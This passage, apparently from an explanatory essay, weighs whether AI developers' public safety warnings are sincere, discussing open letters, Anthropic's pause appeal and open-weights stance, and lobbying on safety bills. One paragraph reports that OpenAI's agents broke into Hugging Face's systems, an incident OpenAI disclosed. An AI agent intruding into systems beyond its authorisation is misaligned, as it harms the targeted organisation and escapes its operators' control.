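The heads of the leading developers have mostly signed warnings that required nothing of them. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes a similar contrast among the first three statements. But executives could have honest reasons for refusing to sign the other two. Altman, for instance, complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Signing a letter that demands something of developers isn't proof of selflessness either. Musk signed the pause letter, but a pause could have given his new company time to catch up.

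The companies usually defend themselves by saying that each would prefer everyone to slow down, but that any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes Anthropic's appeal for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, four months after the company dropped its promise to pause on its own. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic believes this defence, but a company that enjoyed racing and only wanted to look responsible could behave in the same way.

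Motives are just as hard to read in the dispute over open-weight models. Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign a July 2026 letter against restricting them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). It may have worried that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, or disliked cheap competition. The State of AI quotes Amodei's reply that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The letter's sponsor, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, also had an interest, since his company sells chips to people who run such models.

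A self-interested warning can still be true. When Altman signed the same statement as Hinton and Bengio, his signature added little to theirs, but his interests didn't make their judgement any worse. Independent experts matter most when a company is the only source for a claim, such as that its models are close to automating research.

Warnings are also more credible when they are specific and harm the company that makes them. OpenAI's account of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face was embarrassing and described a particular failure, and Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its own training. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, so OpenAI may not have been able to keep it quiet for long. The disclosure was still better evidence of danger than a general statement about extinction, because outsiders could investigate it.

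Outsiders can also check what a company does when a legislature proposes binding rules. A developer that sincerely felt trapped by competition should welcome a law that applied equally to its rivals, even if the law slowed its own work. The Center for AI Safety's charge that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills is therefore more serious than the charge of clever branding. Judging it would require reading the bills and the changes Anthropic asked for, since a company can have good reasons to oppose a badly written safety law.
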